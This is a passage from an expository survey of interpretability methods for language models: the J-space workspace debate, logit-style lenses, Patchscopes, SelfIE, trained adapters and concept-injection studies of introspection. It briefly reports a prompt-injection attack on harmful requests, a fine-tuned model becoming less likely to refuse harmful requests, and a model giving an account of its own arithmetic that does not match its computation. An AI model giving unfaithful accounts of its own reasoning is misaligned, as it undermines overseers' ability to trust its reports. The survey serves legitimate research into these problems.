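The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many specialized processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role, partly because swapping or removing its contents changed what the model reported and how it reasoned. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), leaves open whether Claude is conscious in the way people are. Anthropic invited outside responses and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

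Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, accept many of the parallels in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They agree that the model can report what is in the J-space, that its capacity is limited and that many parts of the network draw on it. In their first draft, they objected that the paper had not shown "ignition", the all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Anthropic later added the experiment with blended countries, which partly answers this objection. They still think it unclear whether the J-space's capacity limits resemble human ones. Twenty-five concepts would be far more than the three or four that most estimates give for human working memory, though they suspect that near-duplicate tokens inflate the number. They also point out that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain.

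Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, write in the same collection that the paper gives strong evidence of a privileged set of representations. They are less sure that these representations form a single unified stream, let alone a workspace in the theory's full sense, partly because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on later tokens. One would expect such directions to have large effects inside the network too, even if they work by unrelated mechanisms. The four writers remain highly uncertain about whether language models have subjective experience.

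One can read an activation as a list of words without settling any of this. Butlin and his co-authors raise another objection that is more relevant to such a reading, which is that the model's own concepts may not match its tokens. It might have one concept for a dog that acts and another for a dog that something happens to, but the vocabulary has no separate tokens for these.

### From tokens to phrases

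Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that they can't make sense of some read-outs in the middle layers, and they don't know whether the cause is noise from the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognize. The linear approximation is another possible cause. A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but the lens multiplies the whole activation by the average derivative, and the layers it replaces are not linear.

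The lens is hard to extend to phrases because a phrase's probability depends on tokens the model hasn't produced yet. The paper offers two workarounds. One is the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of these passages to get a direction for each word, after correcting for how activations vary in general. The template lens can produce "photosynthesis" where the J-lens gives only "phot". But its directions come from contexts where the word is about to appear, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips intermediate steps and gives the answer.

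The oracle lens doesn't need a fixed vocabulary, but it requires training two additional models. One proposes phrases, and the other turns each phrase into a direction. The training rewards sets of phrases whose directions together reconstruct the activation. On some faulty code, the lens produced "delete keys while iterating", while the model's own continuation was just the next line of code. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance after the activations were rescaled.

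Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, propose Concept Lens, a method that needs less compute. They also test the J-lens outside Anthropic, on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In one prompt, Llama-3.1-8B has to infer "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon", and the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens gives the model the prompt and first tokens such as "black", and has it complete them into candidate phrases. It then runs the model on a fixed text that names a candidate, followed by a neutral sentence about Paris. It derives a direction for the candidate from the activations on that sentence and compares this direction with the original activation.

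Over 2,400 prompts per model, this put the right concept in the top ten 36.6% of the time on average, against 21.7% for the template lens. With R-lens, another recent single-token lens, in place of the J-lens, the figure was 54.5%, so the J-lens may not be the best source of first tokens. (Other checks on open models are possible too. Anthropic released its code and helped set up a public demonstration, and the invited commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind includes a replication of some of the findings.)

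The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both puzzles in one pair, although one of them contradicted itself. Concept Lens produced "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one.

Concept Lens shows the model the prompt, so a candidate can come from the text alone, which is again the problem of text inversion. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the right concept 89.9% of the time. The scoring step offers some protection because it compares each candidate with the activation and ignores the probability the model assigned to the phrase. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, so most failures occur because the model never generates the right concept as a candidate. That would be a serious weakness when looking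 for a thought that has little to do with the text, because neither the prompt nor a familiar phrase would suggest it.

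## Putting an activation into a prompt for the model to describe: Patchscopes and SelfIE

To get a sentence instead of a list of tokens, one can patch the activation into a slot in a prompt and let the model continue the text, as in the example where the model answered "Pakistan" for Mohammad Aziz. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this kind of set-up a Patchscope.

### The recipe

A Patchscope has a reading side and a writing side. On the reading side, one runs the target model on some text, the source prompt, and takes the activation at one token position $i$ and one layer $\ell$. On the writing side, one runs the verbalizer on an interpretation prompt as far as layer $\ell^*$ and replaces the vector at the slot, position $i^*$:

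$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}).$$

The remaining layers then run as usual, and the verbalizer generates text. (The paper calls the verbalizer the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the model under study.) The map $f$ converts the vector when the two sides use different coordinates, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The verbalizer receives nothing from the run on the source prompt except this one vector.

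The choices on the writing side determine what kind of tool results:

| Tool | Map | Layer of insertion | Interpretation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Last | Has no effect |
| Tuned lens | Matrix plus offset | Last | Has no effect |
| Token identity | None | Same as the source layer | Random tokens, each repeated once, then the slot |
| Attribute extraction | None | Every layer in turn | "The largest city in x" |
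| Entity description | None | Same as the source layer | Three names with descriptions, then "x" |

The prompt has no effect in the first two rows because there are no attention blocks after the last layer to bring in information from it. The Jacobian lens also fits this scheme, with $J_\ell$ as the map.

### From "Wales" to Diana

The entity-description prompt begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", continues with a description of Samsung, and ends with "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales", took the activation at the last token after each of the early layers, and inserted it at "x". Vicuna continued as follows:

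| Layer | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort" |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King)" |
| 6 | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles" |

At first the activation contains little besides "Wales". Attention then brings in "Princess of" and finally "Diana". The layer-6 description also mentions her beauty and humanitarian work, but the activation need not contain those details, because the verbalizer can supply them from its own weights once the activation identifies Diana.

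Descriptions of activations from the earliest layers are easy to overinterpret. For the input "Will Smith", the verbalizer described Vicuna's layer 1 activation as the Smithsonian museum and Pythia 12B's as the gun maker Smith & Wesson. At that depth the activation represents essentially just "Smith", and the verbalizer completes it into a familiar name, so these descriptions don't show that either model had represented a museum or a gun maker.

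The researchers repeated the test on 200 well-known and 200 obscure entities and measured how closely the descriptions matched Wikipedia's. For Vicuna, the match improved over the first five layers and then slowly declined, and it was much worse for obscure entities. The method itself may cause the decline. If the activation goes in at layer 7, the layers below have already processed the slot as an ordinary "x", and later tokens can still attend to the results of that processing. The researchers call this placeholder contamination. For "Paris Hilton", the model described a socialite at layers 5 and 6, but at layer 7 it wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept".

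A larger verbalizer can help. When Vicuna 13B described Vicuna 7B activations passed through a learned affine map, the descriptions generally improved, although the larger model may also have added facts that the smaller one hadn't learned. Among the Pythia models, the smaller one already gave better descriptions, so there was little room for improvement. Using a verbalizer from a different model family is harder. When Li and colleagues inserted Llama activations into Ministral, an unrelated model of the same size, accuracy on six factual tasks was between 0 and 14%.

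### Next tokens and attributes

The token-identity prompt encourages the verbalizer to repeat whichever token the slot stands for. From the middle layers on, that is often the token the target model is about to output. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the prompt on 2,000 texts with each of four models. From layer 10 upward, its output matched the target model's top prediction more often than either lens did, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. The comparison may understate what a tuned lens can do, because they used a simplified one, fitted by linear regression to the last layer's vectors for 10,000 texts. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on the output distribution with about 65 million tokens.

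To extract attributes from activations, the researchers took sentences that mention, for example, the United States, and put the activation at "States" in place of x in the prompt "The largest city in x". An answer counted as correct if "New York City" appeared within 20 generated tokens. They compared this method with linear probes on twelve tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The Patchscope needed no training data, and it did significantly better on six tasks and significantly worse on one. Its accuracy was 51.0% for a country's currency, compared with 17.7% for the probe, and 47.8% for a company's chief executive, compared with 5.0%.

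Those gaps reflect a limitation of the probe as much as a strength of the Patchscope. A probe can only choose among the answers in its training data, and those rarely include the chief executive of a company it wasn't trained on. On seven further tasks, including capital cities and people's fathers, the probes scored zero. Where many subjects share an answer, as with the position an athlete plays, the probe did about as well as the Patchscope (75.9% against 72.2%). So the experiment shows that it helps not to have to list the answers in advance, but it is weak evidence that a Patchscope extracts more information from the same vector.

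### Counting an answer from any layer

The scoring rule also favours the Patchscope. The researchers inserted each activation at every layer in turn and counted the example as correct if any of the resulting texts contained the answer. The probe had one attempt. If a model has 32 layers and each insertion has an independent 5% chance of producing the answer, this rule gives

$$1-(1-0.05)^{32}\approx 81\%.$$

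Real attempts are far from independent, so the inflation will be smaller. But the tool is meant for people who don't already know the answer, and they have no way to tell which of the 32 texts to believe.

Li and colleagues kept the rule when they tested Patchscopes on Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy averaged 38% over six tasks. The same model got 64% from the input text alone. When they took activations only from layer 15 and inserted them only at the first layer, accuracy on individual tasks fell to between 4% and 22%. Some of this drop may be due to layer 15 itself, because the 38% is an average over source layers 1 to 15.

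The rule was most generous in an experiment on two-step reasoning. Given "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", a model may fail even though it knows that Microsoft created the language and who runs Microsoft. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the activation at the end of the phrase about the company and put it in place of the activation at "of" in "The current CEO of", so that the model could use its own intermediate result in the second step. On 46 such questions, Vicuna 13B answered 19.57% correctly by itself and 50% with the repair. Telling it to think step by step gave 35.71%. (No whole number out of 46 gives that percentage, so this baseline probably used a different number of questions.)

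Here, success with any combination of source layer and insertion layer counted, which allows up to 1,600 attempts per question for a 40-layer model. The step-by-step baseline had only 20 tokens to reason and answer. The researchers also used their knowledge of where each question divides, and they present the result as a proof of concept. It still supports the claim that the activation at the end of the first phrase often contains enough information to identify the company.

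### SelfIE

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) builds on chat models' ability to summarize a message. Its interpretation prompt is a user message of five placeholder tokens, followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The method replaces all five placeholders with the same activation at layer 3, whichever layer the activation came from, and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat completes the reply.

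This is close to one configuration of a Patchscope, but SelfIE adds a relevancy score for each token of the explanation. If $I$ is the interpretation prompt, $h$ the activation and $t_k$ the $k$th token, the score is

$$r_k = P(t_k \mid I, t_{<k}, h) - P(t_k \mid I, t_{<k}).$$

SelfIE's relevancy score measures how much less likely a token would be if the placeholder were left in place instead of being replaced by the activation. If the explanation is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the words after "Mount Everest" may follow without any help from the activation, and would then score near zero. Diana's humanitarian work would probably score low too. But the score can't distinguish a stored fact from an inferred one, so "Pakistan" would still score high if the verbalizer had guessed it from a name.

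Chen and colleagues measured accuracy using descriptions of events in text-based games. After the model read a description, they inserted its activation for one object into a prompt and had the model choose between two possible states of that object. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. The low end of that range isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The 7-billion-parameter version of the model did worse, mainly because 27% of its replies didn't choose either state, compared with 4% for the 70-billion version. An explanation can therefore fail because the model is bad at describing activations, even when the activation contains the information.

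The paper also uses SelfIE as a training signal. Chen and colleagues adjusted layer 15, using one harmful request, until the model no longer judged the explanations of its activations to contain harmful objects. The success rate of a prompt injection on 388 harmful requests then fell from 89.06% to 4.4%. This suggests the explanations are related to something that affects behaviour, but they could be useful for training even if many of them were wrong.

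### Labelling a feature, and the size of the vector

Any vector of the right length can go in the slot, even one that never occurred as an activation. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) inserted the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns when it splits activations into features. They asked the model what the word "X" means, with a feature's direction in place of X, wrote the start of the model's answer, and used its completion as the feature's label. This method doesn't require texts that activate the feature or a second, larger model.

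A direction has no natural magnitude, so the experimenter has to choose a scale $s$ to multiply it by. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the explanations contradicted one another when the scale was too small, and that the model produced generic definitions, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific", when it was too large. The best scale also varied between features.

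Magnitude probably matters so much because each block adds its output to the residual stream but normalizes the vector it reads, so only the proportions within the vector count. Suppose the inserted vector is (0, 0, 1) scaled by $s$, and the next few blocks add (3, 4, 0). The sum is (3, 4, $s$). With $s = 1$, the feature is a small part of the sum. With $s = 100$, the blocks' contribution is so small that the layers can't process the vector into anything more useful. Patchscopes avoided this problem in its entity descriptions because it put each activation back in at the layer it came from, where its magnitude was normal.

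To choose a scale automatically, Kharlapenko and colleagues generated explanations at many scales and ranked them by two measures. One was the cosine similarity between the feature and the layer-16 vector at the last token of the prompt, which indicates whether the signal has reached where the answer begins. The other was the entropy of the first answer token, which tends to rise as the explanations become generic. Combining the measures helped but did not catch every wrong explanation. For example, a feature for "Sara" and "trace" had high similarity even though its explanations were wrong.

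They then checked by hand 100 features in the small model Gemma 2B whose new labels disagreed with the existing ones, according to a judge model. By a lenient standard, only the new label was right in 33 cases and only the old one in 9. By a strict standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The old labels were a weak baseline because they came from GPT-3.5, which had seen only a few examples of each feature.

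The wording of the prompt also affects the description. One feature responded to words beginning with "Char", but when asked for its meaning, the model described giving gifts, presumably because of "charity". A prompt to repeat "X" four times worked better for features like this, which represent a string of letters rather than a meaning.

Both papers found that inserting an activation at a late layer works poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest that too few layers then remain to carry the information to the tokens that make up the answer. In their game experiment, accuracy was generally higher when the activation was inserted before layer 20. The papers differ on which layer to read from. In the attribute tests, activations read from late layers gave worse results, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain by the activation's shift towards the next token. In the game experiment, answers improved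 as activations were read from later layers.

### Training only the map

The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest, because they come from models several generations old and later work uses untrained insertion mainly as a baseline. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning lets models describe their features significantly better than the methods of Chen and Kharlapenko do.

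In February 2026, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, showed that one can leave the language model untouched and train only the map in front of it. Their simplest useful map, or adapter, multiplies the vector by a number and adds an offset:

$$f(h)=\alpha h+b.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to 4,097 learned numbers. The training data were vectors with known descriptions. Some were SAE directions with existing labels, and others came from running the model on "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics and subtracting the average activation. Training raises the probability that the frozen model assigns to the known description. The vector goes in before the first layer, so no layer processes the placeholder, which avoids contamination.

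The table gives the prediction error on held-out descriptions (lower is better):

| Map | Learned numbers | SAE features | Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 | 3.86 |
| Scale | 1 | 4.54 | 3.52 |
| Scale and offset | 4,097 | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| The same plus a low-rank matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Full matrix and offset | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 1.16 |

On SAE features, the full matrix reached an error of 0.64 on its training data but 1.74 on new features, so it had largely memorized the labels. Pepper and colleagues attribute this to SAE directions spreading over nearly all 4,096 dimensions, which lets a full matrix map each one almost separately, like a lookup table. The topic vectors leave less room for memorizing because over 90% of their variance is in about 200 dimensions. Changing the number of labels per vector didn't alter the pattern.

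With the full matrix trained on topics, the model's descriptions of new topics identified the right one out of about 50,000 in 93.7% of cases, compared with 1.3% without training. But the matrix transferred badly to SAE features. To score a feature label, the researchers had a model write short texts that fit the label and counted how many activated the feature. The topic-trained full matrix scored 22.1%, worse than no training (30.1%), while the topic-trained scale and offset scored 39.3%.

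Adapters can also produce better labels than the ones they learned from. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best adapter's labels scored 69.7%. The original labels scored 50.0%, or 60.4% when the researchers could choose among paraphrases. The second figure is the fairer comparison because the adapter also had six candidates per feature. One feature had the training label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which scored 2%. Without training, the model described the feature as a small hill. With an adapter, it wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", which scored 100%. The researchers say they picked this example for effect. Fine-tuning the verbalizer itself gave comparable results on the smaller model.

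About 85% of the improvement on SAE features comes from the offset $b$, which is the same for every vector. To test what the offset contributes, the researchers trained an adapter on labels in capital letters. At a low injection scale all the outputs were in capitals, and at the highest scale only 1.4% were. Accuracy peaked in between. So the offset mainly supplies the form of a typical answer, and the vector supplies the content if the scale is large enough. Failures are hard to notice because the output can still look like a typical answer. Given a vector of zeros, Llama with a topic-trained adapter wrote "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Adapters work over a wider range of scales, but users still have to choose one.

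The most ambitious test used ordinary activations instead of labelled directions. Llama-3.1-8B completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without mentioning Plato. For 500 such prompts, Pepper and colleagues sampled ten descriptions at each combination of layer and 20 token positions. The unstated intermediate name, such as Plato, appeared at least once for 91.0% of prompts with an adapter and 56.4% without. As under the any-layer rule, one success was enough, but here each prompt had 6,400 chances. Among prompts where both methods succeeded at least once, the name appeared in only 4.26% of descriptions with the adapter and 0.38% without.

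Even those hits don't show whether the model identified the author as a step toward answering "Athens". The adapter learned to describe encyclopedia topics, and a good description of *The Republic* would mention Plato anyway.

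## Asking a model directly what is in its own activations

The lenses, Patchscopes and adapters all work on a vector that a researcher has taken out of the model. A simpler method is to ask the model, in ordinary conversation, what it is computing. Its answer depends on its activations, as all its output does. But the model was trained on many human accounts of thinking, and it can produce one of those whether or not it describes the model's own computation.

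### Carrying the one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They built a replacement model, in which learned features stand in for the MLP neurons, and mapped which features led to the answer. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other computed the exact last digit, using a feature that acts like the addition-table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

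When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They also mapped this longer conversation and found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues say the reply doesn't match these paths because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that didn't require the two to match.

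The reply is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but anyone who remembers school arithmetic could have written it without access to Haiku. The evidence against it is indirect, because the replacement model only approximates the original, and the researchers say their maps give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They did check the exact path by intervening on it. When the model was using the same addition to predict the year 1995 in a journal citation, they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, and the prediction changed to 1998.

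### Planting a concept and asking about it

Finding out what really happened in Haiku took a lot of work, and for most questions about a model's state nobody knows the right answer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoids this problem with concept injection, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The researcher adds a vector for a known concept to the model's activations, so the right answer is known, and asks whether the model detects anything.

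To get a vector for "bread", one runs the model on "Tell me about bread", takes the activation just before the reply begins, and subtracts the average activation for other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h^{\ell}(\text{bread}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[h^{\ell}(w)\big].$$

One then adds it to the residual stream at the same layer in a different conversation, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h_i^{\ell} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell} + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}.$$

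In this second conversation, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on some trials. It is then asked whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before the question and continues through the reply. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so the model can't get the answer from the prompt.

Lindsey tested 50 words. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, did the scoring. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network, with a strength of 2. Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one in 100 trials. (A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would manage that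 less than 5% of the time.)

The results depended heavily on both the strength and the layer of the injection. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually denied any injection. At high strengths, the concept took over the reply. With "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When the injection was at a later layer, the model sometimes denied it, wrote the injected word, and only then reported something odd. Random vectors worked much less well than concept vectors. Lindsey had to make them as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 reported only 9 of 100.

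The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. This is a reason to doubt that a model will report a problem unprompted.

### When a report counts as introspection

Lindsey sets out four criteria for calling a report introspective:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
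|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Haiku's carried 1 |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model calls itself a transformer because training taught it to |
| Internality | The influence doesn't run through text the model has already written | A model infers from its own last few sentences that it is obsessed with the sea |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the fact about its state before reporting it | A model begins "I am thinking about" and then outputs whichever word the injection favours |

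Concept injection tests grounding because the researcher changes the model's internal state and checks whether its report changes. Requiring the model to say it detects an injected thought before it names the concept addresses internality. The yes-or-no question addresses the fourth criterion, metacognitive representation. Injecting a vector for "bread" could easily make the model say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say "yes, I detect an injected thought". Lindsey treats that answer as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have found the metacognitive representation itself.

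A model might still answer "yes" without detecting the injection, because the injection could make it more agreeable about everything or less confident in its usual "no". Lindsey tested for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), however, reports that a general shift in the output scores could fully explain the apparent success in its yes-or-no tests.

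That objection doesn't apply to questions that can't be answered yes or no. In the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B identified which of ten sentences had received an injection far more often than chance, but only when the injection was in an early layer. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the model ten labelled tokens and asked it for the label of the altered one, or "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so they didn't need a judge model. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, Gemma-3-12B gave the right position 66% of the time, Qwen3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B 44%, compared with 10% for guessing. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below 10%.

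So at least some models have information about an injection beyond a general push towards "yes". The percentages overstate performance, since Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a calibration round. Llama also gave many false alarms. When nothing had been injected, it correctly answered "none" 63% of the time on average, and only 13% of the time when the labels were shuffled digits.

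### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

Other researchers repeated Lindsey's experiment on open models, where they could also study the mechanism. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), from a group that includes Anthropic researchers, used 500 concepts and Google's Gemma 3 27B. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that can also read images. All of them found models that report injections with few or no false alarms, but the models often fail to name the concept:

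| Model | Source | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | *Did I See It or Think It?* | 61% | 3% | None |

(The figures for the two largest models are from the best layer for each column and leave out incoherent replies.)

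Lederman and Mahowald think that the models detect an anomaly without identifying its content. An injected "bread" vector makes a model likely to write about bread anyway, so a model that has answered "yes" and has to name something may say "bread" without having recognized the concept. Their best evidence is that 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. If the model had partial access to the content, one would expect related guesses, such as "flour" for "bread".

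The timing fits this account. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's replies, while right ones came later, after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35. In another test, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the middle and late layers. Naming the concept seems to have depended on the vector continuing to push the reply towards it.

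*Did I See It or Think It?* compared how often a model names the concept when asked about its thoughts with how often it does so from the injection alone, which tests this idea. Qwen3-VL-8B named the concept in 3.3% of trials when asked and in 8.7% from the injection alone, so asking didn't help. Among the models that followed the instructions in the comparison condition, only Gemma-3-27B did better when asked. It detected and named the concept in 34.7% of trials, without claiming to see it in the image, and gave 3 false alarms in 972 trials. Lederman and Mahowald's account therefore looks right for the Qwen models and less so for Gemma.

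A model that says "yes" when asked whether its activations were altered may only be detecting that its current state is unusual. A test with only normal and injected trials can't distinguish the two, because both are true on exactly the same trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated them by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. When the researchers added "manipulated through the text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

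Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to irregularity in general. They point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector's magnitude passes some threshold would also detect injections, and nobody would call that introspection. Zou and colleagues argue that noticing an internal change is a form of introspection, provided that the report meets Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality and the model does more than turn the change straight into words. They disagree partly about what "introspection" means. A bare "yes" is hard to use for reading activations because it doesn't identify what is unusual, or whether the cause was an injection or a strange prompt.

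### How the "yes" comes about

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B produces its answer. By default, a set of late-layer features, which the paper calls gates, promotes the answer "No". Injecting a concept activates many features in the layers just after the injection. Some are specific to the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite, and others are general. Each contributes weak evidence of a disturbance, and together they suppress the gates.

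To test this, the researchers kept the injection but reset the strongest gates to the values they have without it. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also measured naming separately: they started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let the model finish it. The naming rate fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detecting and naming use largely separate mechanisms.

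Zou and colleagues found a similar separation in the attention blocks of smaller models. About 30 heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports any position, and one or two in a later layer influence which position it reports. When the researchers injected a concept at one token and redirected the later heads' attention to another token, the models most often reported the other token. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no single attention head that mattered for yes-or-no detection in Gemma, but that task doesn't require the model to report a location.

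The default "No" seems to come from later training. Before any chat training, Gemma claimed an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. OLMo-3.1-32B's developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, and the model could tell the two kinds of trial apart only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Ordinary fine-tuning on good replies didn't produce this ability.

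### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

All of this concerns injected vectors, which do not occur in normal use. Researchers can test ordinary self-knowledge by comparing one model with another. If model A has information about itself that model B lacks, A should predict or explain A's behaviour better than B can from the same evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the name "privileged access hypothesis" for the claim that a model can do this with suitable prompting or training.

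The comparison matters because an outsider may do just as well. In earlier work by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences with labels computed from its own activations and learned to predict the labels for new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the words' input vectors, before any layer had processed them. In one version of the task, these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, so the model's success there doesn't show that it was reading its own state. In the other version, the labels had tracked whether a sentence described something unethical. When the researchers replaced them with labels for an arbitrary direction in the activations, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

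Felix Binder and colleagues reported the best-known positive result in 2024. By Lederman and Mahowald's summary, a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, but they note that the first model was also trained for the task and might succeed by simulation, working out what it would answer and then describing that answer. Only a model with the same weights can do this reliably, but it doesn't involve inspecting any internal state.

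*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations instead of predictions. The researchers measured how much a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict that model's behaviour, then substituted an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family. Some of the models write out their reasoning first, which might give their explanations an unfair advantage, but the Gemma 3 models don't and still showed the effect. The result could also come from simulation, or from a model having the same habits in its answers and explanations.

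Siyuan Song and colleagues found in 2025 that some smaller models failed to introspect about their knowledge of language. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they also found that models predict their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens) no better than they predict that of other models. Song and colleagues propose a stricter standard for introspection, which is that a self-report should be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same computation or less.

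These findings conflict less than they seem to. The temperature acts on the scores after the last layer, so it affects the activations only through the text it has helped to produce. An outsider can read that text too, so the model had no private information about the temperature to report. The failure on language is more informative, because knowledge of language does shape the model's scores. There is decent evidence that models have an advantage in predicting and explaining themselves, but little evidence that the advantage comes from reading their activations.

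### Training a model to explain itself

If models don't explain themselves well by default, one can train them to. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* does this for three kinds of explanation: what a feature represents, how changes to internal activations affect the output, and which parts of the input the output depends on. Existing interpretability techniques supply the correct answers. For instance, one can remove part of the input and see whether the output changes. The explainer is then trained to state the result in words, so it is rewarded for matching measurements of the model rather than what people write, as in ordinary training.

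For all three kinds, models learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them. On features, explainers also did better the more similar they were to the target. This suggests that some of the advantage comes simply from a copy of the target using the same coordinates for its activations, whereas an unrelated model has to learn to translate them. Self-explanation matched a nearest-neighbour baseline with only 0.8% of the training examples. Training changes how the model responds, so the trained model is explaining the model as it was before training. This is acceptable, according to the paper, because people want to understand the original model.

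Models can also be trained to report injected concepts. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a fine-tuned DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters correctly reported "volcano", a concept that was not injected during training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a similar project by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, in which a fine-tuned model detected up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named 71.2%, with no false alarms. The model also became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

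The result is more reliable but looks less like introspection. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes its training task as a direct translation of the state, which "one could argue is simply a 'probe'". This may not matter for reading activations, and researchers who train verbalizers on activations abandon the idea of self-report altogether.

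### What right and wrong answers are worth

When Opus 4.1 detects an injected concept and names it before the concept has appeared in its output, its internal state at that moment must have influenced the answer. This inference applies only to the detection and the name. The model also described one injection as "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments. Success with an injected "bread" vector, at a carefully chosen layer and strength, also doesn't show that the model could report a goal or a suspicion that arose without injection.

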